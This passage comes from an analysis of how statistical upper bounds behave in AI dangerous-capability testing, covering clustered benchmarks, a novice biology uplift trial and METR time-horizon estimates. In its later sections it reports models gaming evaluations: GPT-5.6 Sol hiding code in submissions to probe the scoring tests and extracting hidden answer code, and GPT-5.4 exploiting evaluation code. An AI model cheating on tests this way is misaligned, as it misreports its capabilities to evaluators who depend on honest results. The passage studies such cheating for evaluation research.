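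Miller puts this in a formula. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

**(V + W/K) / n,**

where V is the variance in difficulty between questions and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Raising K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread and answers are right or wrong, unlimited repetition removes two thirds of the variance. The remaining third shrinks only if the tester adds questions.

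Different questions can also be related. Several may concern the same passage or be translations of one original, and a model that understands the passage tends to get them all right. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without accounting for such clusters. Accounting for them made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test, RACE-H, and 3.05 times as large on another, DROP, so the simple formula would have made the DROP score look about three times as precise as it was.

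Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

**1 + (m − 1)ρ,**

where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ on two benchmarks. It was about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying templates. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% interval did not widen, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects,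 ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

In a dangerous-capability test, these correlations lead to very different bounds. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of five tasks and fails all 100. The table converts the 100 attempts into an equivalent number of independent ones and then applies the exact formula, so the bounds are approximate.

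| Correlation within a task (ρ) | Equivalent independent attempts | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.037, as on SWE-bench Verified | 59 | 5.0% |
| 0.74, as on GSM-Symbolic | 7 | 36% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

With a 10% line, the model passes in the first two cases and fails in the others. The correction for ρ matters most when the record is clean, as it is here. But because every attempt had the same outcome, the results contain no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the developer cannot tell from the test which case applies.

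Qiu avoids a similar problem by borrowing ρ from other data. For SWE-bench, the published results of ten earlier systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system to within about 3% when the tasks came from two or more projects. Widening the ordinary intervals by a borrowed ρ raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered designs. Resampling the clusters in the test itself, a common alternative, failed completely when all the tasks came from one project. Borrowing worked less well for the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in 16 tries, a measure closer to what matters to an attacker who can keep trying. Coverage for that measure fell as low as 76%.

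Bowyer and colleagues also tested clustered data, and in small samples even Miller's corrected standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. But the simulated data followed that model, so the comparison favoured it.

A cautious tester can avoid estimating ρ by counting each task once. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* similarly based its verdict on a count of its 20 components. Counting them separately under different operating conditions gave 54 clean results, which would have put U at 5.4%, but the paper labelled that count descriptive.

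### A trial with 153 novices

Tests of a model on its own do not show how much it would help a person. Researchers call this help uplift and measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who do not. A common measure is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no effect. If L is a ratio of 2, an upper-bound rule restricts the model unless the trial's upper confidence bound is below 2.

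*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to carry out steps that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Neither group received protocols or technical help, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

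The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Because so few people finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves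 less weight than one planned in advance.

Under a hypothetical twofold threshold, only the upper-bound rule would restrict these models, and it would do so on any of the three estimates, even the one in which people with AI did slightly worse than people without it. For the 1.42 estimate, a one-sided 95% bound would still exceed the threshold. If the uncertainty has the usual lognormal shape, that bound is about 2.4, and the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 13%. Anterola and colleagues sketched a slightly more lenient possible trigger for biological weapons, a twofold improvement at the 90th percentile. On the same assumption, the 90th percentile here is about 2.1, so the estimate would meet that trigger too.

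With a threefold line, all three rules would leave the models unrestricted. Respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. A regulator who considered that doubling intolerable might set L near 5, and the 2025 models would pass easily. However, the forecasts concern a fivefold *estimate*, and a future trial could have an upper bound of 5 with an estimate of only 2 or 3.

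The choice between a ratio and a difference matters just as much. A standard interval for small counts gives an upper bound of about 7 percentage points in favour of AI for the difference in completion rates. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. If L were 15 points, the upper-bound rule would clear the same models that it restricts when L is a doubling. When almost nobody succeeds without help, a doubling is only a few points, and a trial of this size cannot rule it out.

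### What it would take to clear a model

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Under an upper-bound rule, such weak trials lead to restriction almost regardless of how much the model actually helps.

Suppose that 6.6% of novices complete the tasks without AI. If AI has no effect, the usual large-sample approximation implies that a trial would need about 500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of bringing the one-sided 95% upper bound on the ratio of success rates below 2. If AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4, the trial would need about 1,600 people in each group. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million with 153 people in total, although METR notes that most of the costs are fixed.

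Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by counting partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. A threshold based on such steps would be easier to test against, but whoever set it would have to show how reaching an intermediate step relates to finishing a weapon.

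Easier tasks also narrow the interval. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology questions that they could answer at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is above 2, so even the lower-bound rule would restrict the models. The choice of test matters more here than the choice of rule, because answering questions is a different ability from growing cells. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

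Participants in the laboratory study could switch freely between three companies' products, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added partway through. The bound of 2.62 therefore describes what novices gained from the whole set of models offered that summer, so no single company could use it to clear or restrict its own model.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic has tested a newer model with PhD biologists, but they wrote protocols rather than carrying them out. The delay is partly due to trials being slow relative to model releases. METR counts four new frontier models launched during the 2025 trial, and companies usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. The post proposes separate trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests for each model in between. This would work only where a company can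 tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once outsiders have downloaded the model.

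## Upper bounds on the length of task a model can complete

A model's success rate on one dangerous task is weak evidence of its general ability. Measuring general ability requires many tasks of very different difficulty and a way to combine the results. METR combines them into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR publishes its data, code and a 95% interval for each estimate, so outsiders can check how an upper bound on such a scale behaves.

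### From task lengths to a horizon

METR's current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person about a second, and the hardest take between 20 and 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For the other tasks, it relies mainly on expert estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

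METR assumes that the probability p of success at a task depends on the time t that a person needs for it:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).**

For each model, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

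The horizon at any other success rate follows from the same curve:

**horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).**

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6) hours, or about 71 minutes. The 20% horizon is about 121 hours, four times as long as the longest task in the suite. A regulator who sets L at 16 hours must therefore specify a success rate, because this model's horizon is far below L at 80% and far above it at 20%.

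A threshold set at very high reliability would be impossible to test at present. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. That is close to the 299 attempts without a failure that a tester needs to rule out a 1% failure rate.

A shallow curve also makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in performance. If the model in the example succeeded at 40% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and β stayed the same, its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to about 6.

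### Where the interval comes from

METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling its own data. It randomly draws as many task families as the suite contains, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It then refits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. The top of that interval is a one-sided 97.5% upper bound, called U below.

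The procedure treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much the horizon would differ with another sample. According to METR, the choice of tasks in the suite is the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. In January 2026, a METR researcher said they had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

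More attempts at the same tasks would help very little, because a model that passes a task once usually passes it again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. If attempts at a task were independent, all of a model's attempts would have the same result on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's bootstrap allows for this correlation by resampling whole task families and tasks.

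Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score. A regulator could use this by defining L relative to a model already in use, such as twice that model's horizon. The regulator would then need an interval for the ratio of the two horizons, which METR's intervals for single models don't provide.

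### Claude Opus 4.5 on two test suites

In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite with the current one. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite and measured it again on the new one. The table applies a hypothetical threshold, a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, to both results. The results come from two METR posts published that month, a note on the limits of time horizons and the announcement of the new suite.

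| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Estimated horizon | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| 95% interval | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Upper-bound rule, 16-hour line | restrict | do not restrict |

The model's estimated horizon rose by 11% between the two measurements, although the model had not changed. But U fell from over 20 hours to about 12, so the upper-bound rule would have restricted the model on the first measurement and cleared it on the second. The point-estimate and lower-bound rules would have cleared it both times.

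A defender of the upper-bound rule would welcome this result, because the rule is meant to reward better testing. METR could exclude a horizon of 16 hours when it used 31 long tasks, but not when it used 14.

However, some of the new evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. The bootstrap treats every task length as exact, so adding long tasks narrowed the interval despite the uncertainty about how long they take.

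Changing the task suite can also cause a model that previously passed to be restricted. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes (68 to 281) on the old suite to 214 minutes (117 to 480) on the new one. If the limit on the upper bound were 6 hours (360 minutes), GPT-5 would have been cleared on the old suite and restricted on the new one. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to random noise. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 without rigid selection criteria, and it thinks the new suite has a slightly different spread of difficulty. A policy that sets a limit therefore has to specify the suite as well, or a developer could choose whichever suite clears its model.

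Even on a single suite, U varies a little. METR published three intervals for Opus 4.5 on the old suite, each with the same estimate of 289 minutes but with upper bounds of 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes. The differences are probably due to random draws in the bootstrap. A 16-hour threshold would restrict the model under all three bounds, but a 21-hour threshold (1,260 minutes) would clear it under the lowest and restrict it under the other two.

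### Errors that resampling cannot detect

A mistake that METR makes in every resample does not widen the interval. METR corrected one such mistake on 3 March 2026. Its fitting program had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The figures above for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 predate the correction.

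Later that month METR published a note on how much other modelling choices matter.

| Choice or error | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| Penalty on steep curves | removing it lowered them by up to 20% |
| Shape of the curve | reasonable alternatives lower them by up to 35% |
| Noise in human times | a correction might lower them by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
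| Public tasks | leaving them out usually changes them by 5% to 10%, but lowers Opus 4.6 by 40% |
| Weighting of families, or very short tasks | less than 10% |

The shape of the curve matters because METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting program penalizes a failure ten times as heavily where the curve predicts 99.9% success as where it predicts 50%. To reduce this penalty, it chooses a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

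METR tested several alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A curve with the same β for every model predicted them best. On that curve, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours instead of 12. A regulator who wanted the most accurate curve would have good reason to prefer it to the one behind METR's published figures.

The human times are very noisy. METR estimates that four in five timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that four in five expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are the most likely to be overestimates. A strong model's horizon depends heavily on those tasks, so it tends to be too long. To estimate this bias, METR added noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's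 horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR does not consider the method conclusive. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 and always solved one problem that Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

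Most of these changes lower the 50% horizons of recent models. If the changes are right, METR's published U is too high, and a developer who relied on it would restrict models too often. But other curve shapes raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, and METR's rough correction for noise raises them by about 20%. A developer who drew its line on the 80% horizon could therefore release a model that it should have restricted, because U was too low.

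Some corrections are upwards, even for 50% horizons. METR ignores people who failed a task, although their failures suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, finds that counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the whole interval for Opus 4.5 on the new suite moved up by that much, U would be between 15.6 and 17.9 hours, a range that includes the 16-hour line. METR left the failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, so the true correction may be smaller.

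ErnestScribbler also allowed for random uncertainty in the human times, which widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter much more. If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Resampling would not reveal such an error, but more timed attempts by a wider range of people might.

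METR thinks most reasonable alternatives leave the estimate inside the published interval. That is a fair defence of the estimates, but it is less reassuring for an upper-bound rule, because U usually moves with the estimate. If another curve lowered the new estimate for Opus 4.5 by 35%, to about 3 hours 28 minutes, the estimate would still be inside the interval. But if the interval shrank in proportion, U would fall from about 12 hours to 8. With a 10-hour line, the developer would restrict the model under METR's curve and release it under the other, so the policy has to specify the curve before anyone sees the results.

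### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and shared by all the models. They found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

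Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of their method on task families left out of the fitting. Both versions predicted the results better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's statement that alternatives mostly stay inside the intervals therefore has exceptions at short horizons. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates.

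A line on the flat stretch would be a poor trigger. A model would need almost the same ability to reach a line at 3 minutes as one at 25 minutes, although the second is about eight times as long a task. Small errors in measured ability would also cause large errors in the horizon. If difficulty rises there at a quarter of its usual rate, an error that would elsewhere change the horizon by a factor of two would change it by a factor of 2⁴, or 16, which is about the full range from 2 minutes to 30. U would then exceed almost any line on the stretch.

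The strongest models are now far beyond 30 minutes, but the same thing could happen with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than today's should follow the same straight line. The two-month limit proposed on LessWrong, about 340 working hours, is more than ten times the length of any task in METR's suite. If difficulty were almost flat between 30 and 300 hours, a modest improvement could take a model most of the way to that limit, and a developer who expected warning over several doublings would get hardly any. If difficulty rose steeply, the developer would have more time than expected from the trend.

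A regulator could avoid the problem by setting L on a scale of ability without converting it to hours. Nguyen and Fithian estimate such abilities, and after rescaling, their estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. But the time horizon is appealing because people understand hours of work, and a regulator would find it hard to explain an ability limit of, say, 4.2 to the public or to derive it from an estimate of harm.

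Those hours also apply only to the kind of work in the suite. METR found horizons of similar length in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use. A model with a U of 12 hours on software might have a U of 7 to 18 minutes on visual computer tasks. A single threshold in hours would represent different levels of ability in different fields.

### When the tasks become too easy

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, because too few tasks are still difficult for the newest models. This saturation affects the upper confidence bound far more than the lower one.

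The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is within the range METR has tested if a model fails most of the longest tasks, but if the model passes most of them, the horizon is beyond the longest task and its position depends on the slope. The table extends METR's curve, using two different slopes, for a model with a known success rate on 30-hour tasks.

| Success rate on 30-hour tasks | 50% horizon if β = 0.6 | 50% horizon if β = 0.3 |
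|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| 60% | 59 hours | 116 hours |
| 70% | 123 hours | 505 hours |
| 80% | 302 hours | about 3,000 hours |

In the last row, changing only the slope changes the horizon tenfold, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to test which slope is right.

Resampling makes the top of the interval even less stable. Suppose a model always fails 3 of the 31 long tasks and passes the other 28. A random draw of 31 tasks from these, with replacement, has about a 4% chance of including none of the three failures. The percentage would differ in METR's procedure, which draws task families first. In resamples without the failures, the model passes every long task, and the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond 30 hours. These resamples can determine the top of the interval, because it depends on the highest 2.5% of horizons. The bottom is much steadier, because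 every resample still includes many tasks that the model passed.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026, had a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper-bound rule would restrict it at any threshold up to 55 hours, while the lower-bound rule would clear it at any threshold above 8.5 hours. Between those two values, a more than sixfold range, the outcome depends on which rule is used and very little on the test results.

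Cheating was a further problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

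METR calculated the horizon in three ways, according to R&D World. When it counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, the estimate was 11.3 hours and the upper end of the interval was 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

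When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it lost data on several of the longest tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that these were among the most informative in the suite. Losing them makes saturation worse. Discarding the attempts may also raise the estimate, because a model that cheats mainly when it cannot solve a task honestly would have failed many of them without cheating.

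METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is the least cautious of the three scorings for an upper-bound rule. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and a tester who wants an upper bound has to allow for that possibility. Counting the attempt as a failure rules it out, which suits a tester who wants to avoid exaggerating what a model can do. With the two-month line at 340 hours, the developer would release Sol if METR counted cheating as failure, which gives a U of 40 hours, but restrict it if METR discarded those attempts, which gives a U of 11,400 hours.

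GPT-5.4 was an earlier case. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports estimates of 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours with the exploits counted. The two estimates differed by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for Sol. This suggests that scoring matters more as models approach the limit of what the suite can measure, although Sol also cheated unusually often.

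With a 16-hour line, the upper-bound rule restricts Mythos Preview, Sol under every way of scoring, and even Opus 4.5 as METR first measured it. The rule then fails to separate a model with an estimated horizon of under 5 hours from one that may be many times more capable. A 50-hour line would restrict Mythos Preview but not Sol under METR's usual scoring, though their intervals overlap so much that the difference means little. The rule is still correct in a narrow sense, since the tests cannot exclude a horizon above the line. But a model restricted for that reason needs to be tested on harder tasks, because the developer would learn little from running the existing ones a thousand more times.

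### METR's later tests

By mid-August 2026, METR had added no new model to its chart since Mythos Preview, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks over ten business days. One was a competition to speed up the training of a small language model, and another involved judging conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and stressed that it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold. Five tasks can inform an expert's judgement on that question but are too few for a useful statistical bound, because even a model that failed all five would have a 95% upper bound of 45% on the share of such tasks it could do.

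METR published an update on the time horizon on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

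Longer tasks should constrain the upper bound again, provided that the strongest models fail enough of them. But human completion times are harder to measure for longer tasks, since few professionals will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them. If METR has to estimate most of these times, a bootstrap that treats the estimates as exact will produce intervals that are too narrow at the task lengths where a regulator is likely to set a threshold.

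## Choosing the confidence level and the interval

Most of the bounds calculated so far use a 95% confidence level, which is a statistical custom. The custom is not based on how much harm a dangerous model could do, or on what users lose when a developer withholds a harmless one. A developer that can estimate both, even roughly, can work out which confidence level to use.

### What a 95% bound implies about costs

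Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and q the probability, given the test results, that the model's capability is at or above L. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, because restriction is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Releasing it has an expected cost of qM. Restriction is at least as cheap as release when qM ≥ (1 − q)F, which gives

**restrict if q ≥ F / (F + M).**

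M is the extra harm from releasing a dangerous model instead of restricting it. If the planned safeguards would prevent only half the harm, M includes only that half.

When U is a one-sided 95% credible bound, U is at or above L exactly when q is at least 5%. The upper-bound rule then always minimizes expected loss only if F / (F + M) is also 5%, so that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Other confidence levels imply other ratios.

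| One-sided credible bound | Restrict when q is at least | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the median) | 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 39 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 |

A policy that specifies only "95%" could imply that a miss is 19 or 39 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on whether it means a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. A rule based on a one-sided 95% lower bound makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss.

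Suppose a miss would cost $1 billion. If restriction means withholding the model for a month at a cost of $10 million, a miss costs 100 times as much as the restriction, and the developer should use a confidence level of about 99% for the upper bound. If restriction means another round of tests for $100,000, the ratio is 10,000 and the confidence level should be about 99.99%. A policy with several responses that differ in cost therefore needs several confidence levels, with the highest for the cheapest response.

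The choice of confidence level also depends on whose costs count. If the developer would pay for only $50 million of the $1 billion, a miss would cost it five times as much as the month's delay, and it would choose a bound of about 83%. Most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people, which is a reason for a regulator to set the level.

If all success rates are assumed equally likely before testing, a model that fails all 20 attempts has a 10.9% (0.9²¹) probability of having a true success rate of at least 10%. Restricting the model then has a lower expected harm than not restricting it if a miss is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm.

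The formula requires a Bayesian posterior, meaning a probability for the model's capability after the test, which an ordinary confidence bound does not provide. In the earlier example where half of all models are dangerous, a model that fails 29 attempts in a row still has about a one-in-six chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should not release the model until that chance is below 5%, which takes 55 failures in a row, even though the 95% confidence bound is below the line after 29. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the chance after 29 failures is just 0.2%. The confidence bound is the same in both cases, so the 19 to 1 ratio applies to it only when it happens to agree with a Bayesian credible bound.

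### When harm grows with capability

The formula also assumes that every miss is equally harmful, whether the model is just past the threshold or far beyond it. If harm grows with capability, a single percentile leaves out much of what the developer needs to know.

Two hypothetical models have uncertain time horizons, each following a lognormal distribution with a 95th percentile of 16 hours.

| | Model A | Model B |
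|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| 95th percentile | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 99th percentile | 21 hours | 50 hours |
| 99.9th percentile | 29 hours | 183 hours |
| Average horizon, if above 16 hours | 19 hours | 43 hours |

An upper-bound rule at 95% treats the two models the same, wherever the threshold is set. But if harm is proportional to the number of hours above 16, the expected harm from model B is about eight times that from model A, even though B's median is an eighth of A's.

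A second threshold at a higher confidence level would distinguish A from B. If the developer required a 95% bound below 17 hours and a 99.9% bound below 170 hours, it would release A and restrict B. Alternatively, it could use the average beyond the 95th percentile, known in finance as expected shortfall, or calculate the expected harm by multiplying the harm at each capability level by the probability of that level and adding the results. It would then restrict the model if the expected harm prevented by restriction was greater than the cost of restriction.

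These methods suit growing harm better than a single percentile does, but they rely on the upper tail of the distribution, where tests provide the least evidence. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, the interval for its time horizon reached 11,400 hours. An expected-harm calculation would then depend almost entirely on capabilities that nobody had measured, and a small change in the assumed shape of the tail could reverse the decision. A percentile is cruder but easier to check. Using two percentiles, each with its own threshold, is probably a reasonable compromise until tests can constrain the tail.

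A developer that wants to calculate harm directly needs more than test scores. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which link variables such as the quality of AI-written messages or the number of attacks through conditional probabilities. Analysts update the network as evidence arrives. Some of the probabilities would come from test results and others from data on real attacks, so the output would be an estimate of risk. The paper includes a case study of phishing but does not set a threshold.

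### Setting the level by simulation

Developers can also choose a confidence level by simulating the whole testing procedure. They assume a true capability for each simulated model and generate test results with the same number of tasks, scoring and correlations between tasks as the real test. For each candidate confidence level, they calculate U, apply the rule and record whether the decision was right. After many repetitions, they can plot misses against false alarms to compare the levels.

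Suppose the line is a 10% success rate, the test has 100 independent attempts, and the developer uses the exact method for U. Suppose also that testers bring out only four fifths of a model's ability, so a model that could succeed 10% of the time succeeds 8% of the time in the test. The error rates can then be calculated without simulation. The table gives the misses for models with a true rate of 10% and the false alarms for models with a true rate of 5%.

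| Confidence level | Successes allowed | Misses, full elicitation | Misses, weak elicitation | False alarms, weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 45% | 72% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 6 | 12% | 30% | 11% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.8% | 18% | 21% |
| 95% | 4 | 2.4% | 9.0% | 37% |
| 99% | 3 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 57% |

With weak elicitation, the 95% bound misses 9% of the models at the line. A developer that wants to miss no more than 5% must use the 99% bound, which will restrict more than half of the harmless models. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer has to improve the test.

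The same figures can show which of the five levels has the lowest average loss. If one model in ten is dangerous and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the 95% level is best. If a miss is five times as bad, 80% is best. With full elicitation, 80% would be best even at the higher ratio, because dangerous models are rare in this example. Weak elicitation raises the best level and the rarity of dangerous models lowers it, and here the two effects roughly cancel.

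Simulation can also handle features that have no simple formula, such as groups of related tasks or a policy of running extra attempts after a borderline result. But the analyst has to assume values for the true capabilities and the size of any bias, so the developer should repeat the simulation under pessimistic assumptions and look for a confidence level that performs acceptably in most of them.

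### A limit for whales and seals

American fisheries scientists used this method in the 1990s. The Marine Mammal Protection Act requires the government to calculate how many animals human activity can remove each year from a population of whales, dolphins or seals without depleting it:

**limit = minimum population estimate × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor.**

The law requires the minimum estimate to give "reasonable assurance" that the real population is at least that large, but it does not specify a percentile. The danger here is that the population is small, so the scientists needed a lower bound, whereas an AI developer would need an upper bound.

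The National Marine Fisheries Service first proposed the 2.5th percentile, the bottom of a two-sided 95% interval. *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments* (Barlow, Swartz and colleagues, 1995) explains why a workshop in June 1994 rejected it. Simulations showed that, with a recovery factor of 0.5, the 2.5th percentile was lower than necessary to protect the animals, even when the data were substantially biased. Participants also wanted to avoid restricting fishing needlessly.

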